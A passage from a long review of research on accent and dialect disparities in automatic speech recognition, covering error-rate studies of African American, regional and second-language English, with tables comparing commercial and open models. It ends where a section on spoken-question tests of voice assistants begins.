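A perplexity of 50 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard for the model as picking from 50 equally likely words. The companies' own language models were not readily available, so Koenecke and colleagues used three public ones, including GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI. All three had a lower perplexity on the Black speakers' excerpts. GPT-2 averaged 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.

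Yet the same models did badly on some typical sentences of African American English, in which speakers can leave out "is" or "are". GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor", and 570 for "where they from" and 20 for "where are they from". Koenecke and colleagues think the overall average was still lower for Black speakers partly because they used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280). A language model can therefore have a low average perplexity on a dialect and still handle its grammar poorly.

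Finally, they compared 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", which Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said.

| System | Black speakers, WER (%) | White speakers, WER (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28 | 12 | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Google | 17 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 18 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 7 | 1.9 |

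The error rate was again about twice as high for Black speakers, although the words were identical. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because they were trained on too little speech from Black speakers. The matched phrases are good evidence that pronunciation alone can produce a large gap. But Koenecke and colleagues could not vary the training speech, so the phrases don't show whether a shortage of it caused the gap.

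The comparison also can't rule out grammar as a cause of errors. A phrase qualified only if speakers from both groups had said it word for word, so the test left out most of the sentences in which the two dialects differ. The ratio between the groups' error rates stayed about the same, but the average gap shrank from 16 percentage points on the full excerpts to about 10 on the matched phrases. Short, common phrases are easier to recognise whoever says them, which would explain some of the change, but differences in grammar may also have contributed.

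### Dialect, region or recording quality?

Error rates for the Black speakers rose with the number of dialect features they used. A linguist counted these features in 150 excerpts, including pronunciations such as "at" without its final consonant and grammar such as "it done changed". Speakers in Rochester used about one feature every 21 words and had a median error rate of 20%. The figures were one every 11 words and 31% in Washington, and one every five words and 38% in Princeville. Rochester's error rate was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Seven in eight of the features were matters of pronunciation, which may be why pronunciation seems to matter so much more than grammar.

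The Princeville recordings weaken this comparison because interviewers made them on cassette tape in 2004, while the other interviews were recorded digitally between 2014 and 2017. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) attributes the gap to recording quality as well as dialect. Old tapes can't explain the high error rate in Washington, though, because those interviews were digital.

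The Black and white speakers also came from opposite sides of the country. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by testing 16 long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups. They all read listed words in the frame "write ___ today". Across the 2022 versions of four commercial systems, the error rate averaged 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Mexican American speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. IBM's system had the same rate, 21%, for African American and white speakers. Four people per group are too few for a reliable estimate, but the average gap between Black and white speakers remained when region, wording and recording conditions were the same.

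### A verb that recognisers rewrite

Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested the effect of grammar by comparing two uses of "be". In African American English, "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. Standard English lacks this habitual "be" but uses the word in sentences such as "They might be in the house". Martin and Tang found 376 habitual uses of "be" and 2,974 other uses in interviews with Black speakers from the collection that Koenecke and colleagues had used. The word sounds the same in both uses and the examples come from the same community, so accent should have little effect on the comparison.

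Google's recogniser got 72% of the ordinary uses of "be" right but only 33% of the habitual ones. DeepSpeech, an open-source system, got 39% and 8%. Martin and Tang counted an answer as wrong if it changed the type of "be", so transcribing a habitual "be" as "I'll be in my office by 7:30" was a mistake even though the word appears. The difference remained when they allowed for speaking speed, noise, the amount of context and errors in the surrounding words.

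These figures are for single utterances. When Martin and Tang gave Google's system everything the speaker had said in that turn, its accuracy on ordinary "be" rose to 77%, but its accuracy on habitual "be" fell to 29%. Perhaps the extra context made the language model favour standard English more strongly. DeepSpeech improved on both uses, so more context does not always have this effect. Google's system also made more errors on the words around habitual "be". In single utterances, its error rate on the words before a habitual "be" was 55%, compared with 37% before other uses.

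These results are compatible with those of Koenecke and colleagues. The collection contains only three or four examples of habitual "be" per hour, so a recogniser could miss every one without much effect on its overall error rate. The mistakes can still matter to the speaker, since a statement about a habit may be transcribed as one about the future. A later study, *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English*, says that such errors often arise because features unique to the dialect are rare in training data. To fill that gap, a developer would need speech or text in which people use the dialect's own grammar, which recordings of Black speakers reading standard sentences would not provide.

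### Which sounds go wrong

Among native speakers, vowels cause many of the errors. For *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), Lai, van Hell and Lipski recorded people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading two texts aloud, then processed the recordings with DARLA, an automatic tool for linguists. DARLA had a higher error rate on speech sounds for the Tennesseans. Lai and colleagues attribute 50.2% of the errors in the southern recordings to the Southern Vowel Shift, a linked change in several vowels that can make "bet" sound more like "bait", and "bait" more like "bite".

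In a shift, unlike a merger, the vowels can stay distinct while they move. A shift therefore need not add to the irreducible error, and a recogniser with enough southern training speech could learn the new positions. Some of the same confusions would probably happen without the shift, so half may overestimate its effect. DARLA is also a weak recogniser by current standards, with word error rates of 59.5% for Southern English and 47.2% for Midland English in a related study of Appalachian speech, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*. These results are a better guide to which vowels cause trouble than to the size of the gap in a modern system.

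Scott and colleagues also blame vowels, especially the merger of "pin" and "pen" and the vowels of "cot" and "caught". They found that systems made errors on speakers who keep "cot" and "caught" apart, such as writing "cot" for "caught". It would be odd if this difficulty were inherent, because these speakers give the recogniser more information than those who merge the vowels. The errors are easier to explain if the systems had learned mostly from people who pronounce "cot" and "caught" the same way.

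However, the three features with published counts coincided with only 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made on African American speakers. White speakers also kept "cot" and "caught" apart almost as often as African American speakers did. Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation, rather than vocabulary or grammar, is the main cause of the gap, but everyone read the same word list, so their experiment could not have detected an effect of grammar.

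A second-language speaker's first language helps predict the recogniser's errors. In *Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes*, Choe, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran Otter, a commercial transcription service, on recordings of 1,227 people reading the same short passage. Otter made more errors on groups of consonants, such as writing "asked" for "ask", when the speaker's first language does not allow such groups at the start or end of a syllable. For each speaker of one of these languages, which include Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, Otter made about 0.4 more of these errors than the average across language types.

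Confusions such as "back" for "bag" were least common for speakers whose first language distinguishes these consonants as English does. But this group consisted of English, German and Swiss German speakers, so the comparison was partly between native speakers and learners. Vowel errors were concentrated among speakers whose first language makes fewer vowel distinctions than English. Thai and Vietnamese, for example, lack the contrast between the vowels of "ship" and "sheep", and Otter transcribed a Vietnamese speaker's "thick slabs" as "techs lab".

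Some of these errors may come from true mergers, and others from distinctions that the speaker makes but the recogniser has not learned. Choe and colleagues can't separate these cases, because they compared Otter's output with the text and did not test whether human listeners could make out the intended sounds. They cite an earlier study by the same group in which Otter was more accurate on the accents it claims to support, but less accurate on speakers of tonal languages such as Mandarin, even after accounting for whether their accents were supported. That could mean training coverage doesn't fully explain the difficulty, although a company's list of supported accents doesn't show how much speech it has in each.

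Sounds that seem to be missing may leave traces. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, studied African American English pronunciations such as "tes" for "test". They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the vectors inside two networks, Whisper-small and wav2vec 2.0, which learns from untranscribed speech. If a probe can tell from these vectors whether a speaker has dropped a "t" or a "d", the network has kept information about the missing sound.

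Mojarad and Tang report that after speakers dropped the final consonant, the "n" in a word like "went" still differed from the "n" in a word like "send". If the difference is in the sound itself, dropping a consonant often merges words only partly, and a recogniser could learn to tell some of them apart by sound alone. But the networks processed the whole utterance, so the clue may have come from neighbouring words. Software was also used to identify the dropped consonants, and it may have counted some faint ones as missing.

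### Words that nobody said

Some errors have little to do with individual sounds. Ginjala and colleagues tested their nine recognisers on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, including 511 recordings by speakers with Indian accents. Three of the nine were versions of Whisper, and the largest, large-v3, did worse on the Indian accents than the smallest, which has about a sixth as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). The table breaks their word error rates into the three types of error, in percent. The deletion rates are the total minus the published substitution and insertion rates.

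| Model | Total | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 17.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Whisper-medium | 13.2 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 19.0 | 8.3 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Large-v3 confused and missed the fewest words of the three, and its error rate without insertions would have been 9.4%. Loops made up 43% of the inserted words. In one, a sentence about a man called Boyd who was unpopular with his officers came out as "the 1st day of the" over and over. A single loop can add dozens of words, so a few recordings may account for much of the increase. Elsewhere, large-v3 replaced "grow sea monkeys" with the fluent but wrong "go and see what happens".

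The problem was specific to certain accents and models. Large-v3's insertion rate was only 1.0% for American speakers and 0.5% for Canadians. All five recognisers with an LLM decoder had insertion rates below 3.1% on the same Indian recordings.

Ginjala and colleagues also inserted silence at a random point in each recording. When the silence was three-quarters as long as the original recording, large-v3's error rate for Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, while its error rate for accents from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%. Adding silence doesn't make the speech itself any clearer, so at least some of the original errors on Indian accents can't have come from ambiguous sounds. With silence a quarter as long as the recording, Whisper-small's error rate for African accents more than quadrupled, while its error rate for Canadian accents barely changed.

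### Compression and language-model decoders

LLM-based recognisers differ in how much they compress the audio before the LLM receives it. Heavy compression gives the LLM less to process, but it may discard details that distinguish one vowel from another. The table compares the five LLM-based models on six accent groups: African, Australian, Canadian, English, Indian and American.

| Model | Compression | Lowest WER (%) | Highest WER (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
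|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | Low | 4.1 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Low | 4.4 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Medium | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | High | 3.1 | 10.4 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | High | 4.3 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 3.7 |

Indian or African accents had the highest error rate in every model. Among the three models with around 2 billion parameters, those that compressed the audio less had smaller accent gaps. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that compression predicts accent fairness better than LLM size does. But the smaller Qwen3 model compresses the audio as little as the larger one, and its accent gap in percentage points is about the same as Granite-Speech-2B's. Differences between ethnic groups also show the opposite pattern, with a ratio of 2.5 for Granite-Speech-2B and 3.0 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. If compression mainly discarded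 phonetic detail, we would expect it to widen both kinds of gap.

LLM decoders are trained mostly on standard written English, so they might "correct" other varieties more aggressively than older decoders do. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign of this in Fair-Speech, the collection in which Americans of different ethnic groups read the same prompts. The ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate was 2.3 to 3.7 for the LLM-based models, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 for Whisper. However, people who read prompts don't use their own grammar, so the test can't show what an LLM would do with a habitual "be".

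Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups in all nine models. In Whisper-large-v3, their rate was 10.2%, against 9.4% for white speakers, a difference that may be due to chance. Both rates were about three times the 3.3% for Asian speakers. But white Americans probably don't have an inherently difficult accent, because Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 2.8% for both white and Asian speakers on the same recordings.

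Comparing these recognisers does not isolate the effect of design, because they also differ in their training data, as Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen3 might have smaller accent gaps because its developers trained it on more varied speech. Even the Whisper models differ in more than size, since large-v3 divides the sound into 128 frequency bands and the smaller two use 80. The two Granite models allow a more controlled comparison because they share an encoder. The version with the larger LLM had a higher error rate for African accents, 16.1% against 10.0%, so a larger LLM does not reliably help. To measure the effect of design, researchers would have to train different designs on the same speech.

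### Accent inside the network

Researchers can also look for accent in a recogniser's internal layers. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, trained probes to identify seven accents from the vectors inside a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. The probes worked best in layers 2 to 4, with 96.3% accuracy in layer 3. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) reports that accent remained identifiable deep into the network in two other recognisers. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) finds that the pattern for accent across layers falls between the patterns for speech sounds and speaker identity. That makes sense, since an accent consists partly of shared sounds and partly of personal habits.

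A probe may identify an accent even if that accent doesn't cause errors. It may even be detecting differences in microphones or background noise, which Parekh did not control for. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, measured errors directly. They used networks trained on untranscribed speech, fitted a very simple recogniser to the output of each layer, and compared error rates across groups of speakers.

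Non-native speakers and children had higher error rates from the first layers onward, and the gaps were largest in the layers with the best overall recognition. The gaps grew partly because a layer that is useless for recognition gets nearly every word wrong for everybody, which leaves little room for a gap.

Two other results are harder to explain by training coverage alone. Fine-tuning made the networks more accurate but left the gaps between groups about the same. A network trained only on French showed the same pattern for non-native speakers of English as networks trained on English. Herron and colleagues conclude that some groups in these collections are probably inherently harder to model.

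The fine-tuning result is the weaker evidence, because Herron and colleagues used general English recordings rather than extra speech from the groups with the most errors. When Garg and colleagues fine-tuned on African American English, the gap narrowed. The French network is the stronger challenge, because it had no prior advantage on native English. The simple recognisers did learn from English speech, but Herron and colleagues describe those recordings as balanced between demographic groups. Variation among learners is a plausible explanation. For American regional dialects, the French network showed no significant link between a layer's accuracy and the size of the gap.

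If accent information were the cause of the errors, removing it should help. Parekh tested this on 700 recordings by halving the part of each vector that lay along eight accent-related directions:

e′ = e − 0.5 × Pe

Here e is the original vector, and P projects it onto those directions. The average word error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best and worst accents grew from 21.3 to 21.7 percentage points. With only 100 recordings per accent, such small changes could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Parekh suggests that the directions that separate accents also separate speech sounds. There is also a theoretical reason to expect no benefit, since a single model for several accents needs information about which accent the speaker has.

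Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, kept the accent information but moved the vectors of accented speech towards those of standard speech:

h′ = h + α × d

In this formula, h is a vector from one layer, d points from the average for accented speech to the average for standard speech, and α sets the size of the step. Every vector moves by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same at that layer, and distinct vowels remain distinct. Parekh's method instead shrinks any difference that lies along the accent directions.

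Sun and colleagues applied the shift to Qwen2-Audio-7B, an LLM that accepts audio, without retraining it. Applying it in the middle layers worked best. The error rate fell from 26.7% to 6.8% for Scottish speakers and from 14.3% to 10.2% for Hindi speakers.

These improvements would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues chose half of the test recordings because the model had made mistakes on them, which inflated the starting error rates. They also tried 32 layers and four step sizes on the same recordings, which increases the chance of finding a setting that happens to suit those recordings. The error rate fell most for Canadians, from 37.3% to 3.5%, even though Canadians had the lowest error rate of any accent group in seven of the nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested. The correction may therefore be fixing something other than their accent. If the method also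 works on ordinary recordings, it would mean that a trained network can contain the distinctions it needs for an accent and still fail to use them.

### Is it only the data?

Read strictly, the claim that training data alone explains accent gaps is false. Whisper-large-v3 made fewer mistakes on the Indian recordings when Ginjala and colleagues added silence to them, although its training data had not changed. Better data might have prevented the invented words, but if "data" covers every fault that some training set could fix, the claim rules out almost nothing.

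There is still little evidence that any native accent is inherently hard to recognise. Shifted vowels and a habitual "be" follow rules that a recogniser could learn, and inserted words are system errors rather than features of the accent. This gives some reason to think recognisers could reach similar accuracy across native accents, because developers can change the decoder and the compression as well as the training speech, and are responsible for all three. The case for inherent difficulty is stronger for second-language speakers, given the result from the French network.

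The equal-data reading becomes harder to test. If researchers train one recogniser on equal amounts of Scottish and Indian English and it makes more errors on the Indian speakers, the accent could be harder, or the recogniser's design could be worse at handling it. To find out which, they would have to repeat the training with several designs and see whether the same accent produced more errors each time.

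## Audits that compare accents on the same systems

An audit tests finished recognisers on speech in several accents and compares the error rates. Auditors often include systems from different companies, so they can see whether an accent is difficult for one system or for many. But they have no control over the training data, and companies rarely disclose what it contains. An audit can therefore show which speakers a product serves worse, but it can seldom explain why.

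Audits are better at refuting a claim of inherent difficulty than at proving one. Suppose one system makes twice as many errors on Scottish speakers as on Americans, while another makes about the same number on both. Both systems received the same recordings, so the accent alone can't be the cause of the first system's extra errors. If every system does badly on Scottish speakers, the accent might be harder, but the companies might also all have trained on too little Scottish speech, or the Scottish recordings might be noisier.

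The early audits covered only a few accents. Tatman (2017) found that YouTube's automatic captions contained more errors for Scottish speakers than for speakers from California and New Zealand. Markl (2022) found more errors for stigmatised British accents than for favoured ones, and concluded that British recognisers reproduce the existing hierarchy of accents. DiChristofano and colleagues, who summarise both studies, looked for a similar hierarchy among countries.

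### One paragraph, 2,713 readers

In 2021, researchers sent recordings from the Speech Accent Archive to the speech-to-text services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The archive has recordings of 2,713 speakers from 171 countries, with 212 different first languages. Each speaker reads the same 69-word paragraph, which begins "Please call Stella" and continues with a shopping list. Linguists wrote it to include most of the consonants, vowels and consonant groups of English.

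Because every speaker reads the same text, differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain the gaps between accents. But the text is probably harder to recognise than ordinary speech, since context does little to help a recogniser predict a phrase like "five thick slabs of blue cheese". The gaps could be smaller in everyday use.

The score is word information lost, which runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect transcript. If a service gets 60 of the 69 words right and substitutes wrong words for the other nine, it scores 0.24 and has a word error rate of 13%. DiChristofano and colleagues chose this measure partly because high word error rates can distort a regression.

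On average, the score was 0.14 lower (better) for people whose first language was English. The difference was 0.17 on Google, 0.14 on Amazon and 0.11 on Microsoft. Among speakers of the ten most common first languages in the archive, English speakers did best, followed by Dutch and German speakers. Mandarin, Spanish and Russian speakers did worst.

DiChristofano and colleagues set all three services to American English, because three-quarters of the speakers lived or had lived in the United States. To test whether this caused the gap, they ran the recordings through all 16 of Google's English settings, including those for India, Nigeria and Singapore, and kept the best transcript for each person. The gap shrank only from 0.17 to 0.14. When they allowed only the second-language speakers to use the other settings, it was still 0.10. Real users could not get even these results, because choosing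 the best transcript requires knowing what the person said.

### What went with fewer errors

They then used a regression, which estimates how the score changes with one characteristic of the speaker when the others stay the same. One characteristic was whether the speaker was born in a country that belonged to NATO, the American-led military alliance, in January 2022. They used this to measure how close the country was to US political power.

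The table gives the main estimates as changes in the square root of word information lost, which suits the statistical method better than the raw score. Negative numbers mean fewer errors, and an asterisk marks estimates that were not statistically significant.

| Characteristic | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in a NATO country | −0.060 | −0.041 | −0.042 |
| Born in the United States (added to the NATO figure) | −0.003* | −0.134 | −0.041 |
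| First language is Germanic | −0.073 | −0.082 | −0.076 |
| First language is English (added to the Germanic figure) | +0.045 | +0.123 | +0.042* |
| Each year later that the person began speaking English | +0.006 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
| Has lived in an English-speaking country | −0.036 | −0.053 | −0.041 |

For Amazon, the regression predicts a score of about 0.24 for a 30-year-old woman born outside NATO who began learning English at school when she was ten, has never lived in an English-speaking country, and has a first language that isn't Germanic. For an otherwise identical woman born in a NATO country, it predicts 0.19. If all the errors are substitutions, those scores mean about nine and seven wrong words out of 69. The difference is also about two words on Google, and about one on Microsoft. On Amazon and Google, being born in a NATO country was associated with about as much improvement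 as starting English ten years earlier.

The positive figures for English as a first language don't mean native speakers had more errors overall, because the Germanic figure and the benefit of an early start also apply to them, and the figure for American birth applies to many. On Google, much of their advantage is associated with being born in the United States. Part of that advantage comes from the American setting, since the figure for American birth fell from 0.134 to 0.081 when Google could use all 16 settings.

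### Does politics explain the pattern?

A recogniser has no data on where a speaker was born, so political alignment can affect its errors only through how people speak and whose speech the developers collected. American companies may well have more customers, partners and recordings in allied countries. But NATO membership is also correlated with other things that affect pronunciation.

One is the speaker's first language. The regression controls for its similarity to English only with a variable for whether it is Germanic. Among the non-Germanic languages, the NATO group includes French, Italian and Polish, while the other group includes Mandarin, Arabic, Japanese and Vietnamese. The regression treats French and Vietnamese as equally distant from English, although French shares far more vocabulary with it.

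Another is schooling, since most NATO countries are fairly rich and their schools may teach English better. The regression accounts for when people began speaking English and whether they learned it in class or in daily life, but not for how good the lessons were or how much English they heard on television.

NATO membership is also a rough measure of alignment with the United States. Australia, Japan and South Korea are close American allies but don't belong to NATO, and Finland and Sweden joined only after January 2022. Comparing people who share a first language, such as Spanish speakers from Spain and Mexico or Portuguese speakers from Portugal and Brazil, would be more informative. If the Spaniards and the Portuguese still did better, differences between language families could not explain it, although schooling could.

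The regression also treats the 2,713 speakers as independent, but NATO membership is assigned by country. Everyone born in Poland has the same value for it, and most also share a language and a school system. For the NATO question, the effective sample size is closer to the 171 countries than to the 2,713 people, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow. All the characteristics together explained only 25% to 33% of the variation in scores.

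Russian speakers were among the three worst-served groups in this audit, which fits the political reading. But in the training experiment by Shi and colleagues, which used equal hours for each accent, they had the lowest error rate. The two studies used different speakers and texts, but a Russian accent evidently isn't hard for a recogniser trained on enough of it. The commercial services were probably trained on too little, whether for political reasons or because their developers saw a smaller market. Chinese speakers were poorly recognised in both studies, so a lack of training data may not be the only cause for them.

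### Speakers of tone languages

Chan and colleagues (2022), cited by Choe and colleagues, used the same archive to look for a linguistic cause of Otter's errors. They found that Otter made more errors for people whose first language is a tone language, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, in which a syllable's pitch can change which word it is.

Tone itself may not be the cause, because English words rarely depend on pitch and the frequency bands that most recognisers use represent pitch only roughly. Some tone languages, such as Vietnamese, also restrict groups of consonants and lack some English vowel contrasts, and Choe and colleagues linked both features to Otter's errors.

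Nearly all countries where most people speak a tone language are outside NATO, so tone and NATO membership could explain some of the same errors. The regression by DiChristofano and colleagues has no term for tone, and part of its NATO effect could come from Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai speakers. A regression that included both would show whether either has an effect after accounting for the other. An effect of tone would still not prove that these accents are inherently hard, since their speakers may also be scarce in the training data.

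### From reading to conversation

People often speak more carefully when they read aloud, which can mask their accent. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses almost 40 hours of video calls between friends and acquaintances, who described their own accents in more than 40 ways. Whisper got 19.7% of the words wrong in the test conversations, and an unnamed company's service got 18.7% wrong. On clearly read American audiobooks, the figures were 2.7% and 3.8%. Most of that difference probably comes from the change from reading to conversation rather than from accent.

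To compare accents, Sanabria and colleagues used only conversations in which both people spoke the same native variety of English. They left out second-language speakers, who vary too much for such a comparison. All the systems did worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English. The differences were largest for wav2vec 2.0, while Whisper and the commercial service were more consistent across accents, perhaps because they were trained on more varied speech. The commercial service automatically picks from separate models for different accents. Picking the model by hand made no notable difference, so misidentified accents were probably not the main problem.

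### Fourteen accents in call-centre conversations

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more recent test from the speech technology company AppTek. Pairs of people acted out unscripted calls between a customer and an agent about subjects such as banking and travel. The collection contains 128.6 hours of speech from 156 people with 14 accents. None of it was public before, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on it. Professional annotators, who were native English speakers or familiar with the accent, transcribed everything by hand.

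Beck and colleagues tested 12 models that anyone can download. The table gives the word error rates in percent.

| Accent | Speakers | Average of 12 models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 10 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| General American | 14 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Southern American | 10 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 13.7 |
| Irish | 10 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Canadian | 10 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 16.4 |
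| African American English | 10 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 15.3 |
| British | 10 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 16.6 |
| South African | 16 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Welsh | 10 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 16.6 |
| Mexican | 10 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 18.4 |
| Indian | 13 | 13.9 | 9.4 | 33.0 |
| Scottish | 12 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 17.4 |
| Chinese | 11 | 14.6 | 10.3 | 20.1 |
| Singaporean | 10 | 14.8 | 10.9 | 19.1 |

The Australian speakers had a lower error rate than the General American ones in all 12 models. This doesn't fit the obvious theory that recognisers learn American English and do worse the further an accent is from it. Australian vowels are quite far from American ones, and Australians, unlike most Americans, drop the "r" in words like "court". Canadians, whose accent is much closer to General American, had a higher error rate than Australians, Southerners and Irish speakers.

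Distance from American English therefore can't fully explain these results. But they don't establish that Australian English is especially easy, either. British speakers had almost twice the Australian error rate, although southern English and Australian accents have a lot in common. Developers may have trained the models on plenty of Australian speech, or these ten Australians may have spoken clearly. The agreement between the 12 models doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because they all transcribed the same ten people.

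### What ten speakers can show

Individual speakers of one accent can differ a great deal. In the recordings by Hung and colleagues, two men with the same London accent had error rates at least 13 percentage points apart. Suppose the spread in the call-centre recordings is much smaller, with a standard deviation of 4 points among speakers of one accent. The average for ten speakers then has a standard error of

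4 ÷ √10 = 1.3 points

and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.8 points. Differences below about 3.5 points could easily be due to chance.

On that assumption, the Australian lead of 0.9 points over General American means very little, and so does the order of the accents between Irish and Mexican. The 7.7-point difference between General American and Singaporean speakers is too large to dismiss that way. The Canadian result looks like an accident of the sample or the recordings, especially since Canadians did best in most of the models Ginjala and colleagues tested.

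The groups also differ in ways other than accent. Nine of the ten speakers of African American English were women, and in the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used, recognisers made far fewer errors on Black women than on Black men. The average for a group with more men might therefore be higher than 10.1%. All the Chinese speakers were under 30, and none of the Southerners were.

Some of the labels are misleading too. Most of the South African speakers gave Zulu as their main native language, so their 11.9% error rate is little evidence of how well the systems recognize South Africans who grew up speaking English. That rate was still almost the same as the British speakers' rate.

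Because nobody had a script, the groups also used different words. The Singaporean transcripts include the short particles that Singaporeans add to sentences, and each one a recogniser leaves out counts as an error. Part of the Singaporean gap may therefore come from dialect rather than accent. The Speech Accent Archive avoids this problem by having everyone read the same passage, but it therefore doesn't test natural speech.

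### When the model is the outlier

An average over models can hide one model's failure. Whisper-large-v2 got 33.0% of the Indian speakers' words wrong, while Whisper-large-v3 got 11.9% wrong on the same recordings. Without large-v2, the Indian average would fall from 13.9% to 12.2%, the same as the Mexican average. Large-v2 may have invented or repeated text, as Ginjala and colleagues found with large-v3, but the published error rates don't separate insertions from other mistakes.

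How an audit cuts up its recordings also affects the error rates. Most of these models need short clips, so Beck and colleagues first had to split the calls. Whisper-large-v3's error rate averaged 10.7% across the accents when people marked the cuts by hand, 15.0% with the pause-detecting software used for the accent comparison, and 42.9% with a cut every 30 seconds. An audit that used the 30-second cuts would have measured mostly how well Whisper transcribes broken sentences. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% with every method.

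A model with a lower average error rate can still have a larger relative gap between accents. NVIDIA's Canary-1B had an average error rate of 11.2%, and its rate for the worst accent was 2.3 times its rate for the best. NVIDIA's Parakeet v3 averaged 9.2%, but the ratio was 2.5. In percentage points, Parakeet's gap was slightly smaller, at 7.7 against Canary's 8.3. Beck and colleagues report the relative gaps as 26% and 48% in their text, but they are 126% and 148% when calculated from the error rates in their table.

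The results are encouraging for the reachable-accuracy and one-model readings. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had error rates between 4.7% and 11.1% on all 14 accents, without adjustment for the speaker. Its worst result, for Scottish speakers, is about the same as the 11% that Jurafsky and Martin report for family phone calls around 2023–24, though the two kinds of call may not be equally hard. The audit can't be used to test the equal-data reading because the training data is unknown.

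### The same models on YouTube speech

If some accents were inherently harder than others, they should rank in roughly the same order in different collections. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems, including several commercial ones, on ten hours of YouTube speech for each of six accents: Chinese, Filipino, Indian, Japanese, Scottish and Singaporean. Four of these accents are also in the call-centre collection, and both audits included Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Whisper-large-v3. The table compares the word error rates in percent.

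| Accent | Qwen3, calls | Qwen3, YouTube | Whisper, calls | Whisper, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 10.3 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Singaporean | 10.9 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Chinese | 10.3 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| Scottish | 11.1 | 24.3 | 17.3 | 27.2 |

On the calls, Qwen3 made almost the same number of errors on all four accents. On YouTube, its error rate for Scottish speakers was more than three times its rate for Indian speakers. Whisper made the most errors on Chinese speakers in the calls and on Scottish speakers on YouTube. Because the models were the same, the differences between the calls and YouTube must come from the speakers, what they said, how the researchers prepared the recordings, or the recording quality. Neither set of figures can therefore be treated as a general accent gap between Scottish and Indian English.

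How Tu and colleagues chose their recordings may have widened the Scottish gap. They kept a YouTube channel only if its description, titles, comments and other public information consistently pointed to the target accent. Scottish people who make their nationality clear online may have broader accents than average and use more Scots words. Indian channels might include more lectures and tutorials, which are easier to transcribe, though this is a guess.

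Scottish speakers had the highest error rate on 12 of the 15 systems, and Indian speakers had the lowest on 14. Most systems therefore transcribed people with a native accent less accurately than Chinese or Japanese speakers of English, although second-language speakers usually do worst. Too little Scottish speech in training is a more likely reason for the high error rates across systems than an inherently hard accent, because Glaswegian listeners in the experiment by Adank and colleagues understood Glaswegian about as well as southern English.

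There were exceptions. Microsoft's Azure service got 33.0% of words wrong for Indian speakers, its worst result, while nine of the other 14 systems were below 10% on the same recordings. Someone who audited only Azure might conclude that Indian English is hard to recognize. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe got 66.1% wrong for Chinese speakers, and one of the Chinese systems got 72.1% wrong for Japanese speakers, although others got about 13% and 15% wrong. Ambiguous sounds alone can't explain error rates that high.

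The YouTube results include no American or southern English speakers, so they can't show how much worse recognition was for any of the six accents than for a standard one.

### Voice assistants and synthetic accents

Many people now talk to AI models that answer in speech, and the developers may not offer a transcript that an auditor could score. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) tested two such models in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* by asking spoken comprehension questions and checking the answers. They had a Google speech synthesiser read the same 120 texts in 24 voices, six for each of four accents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

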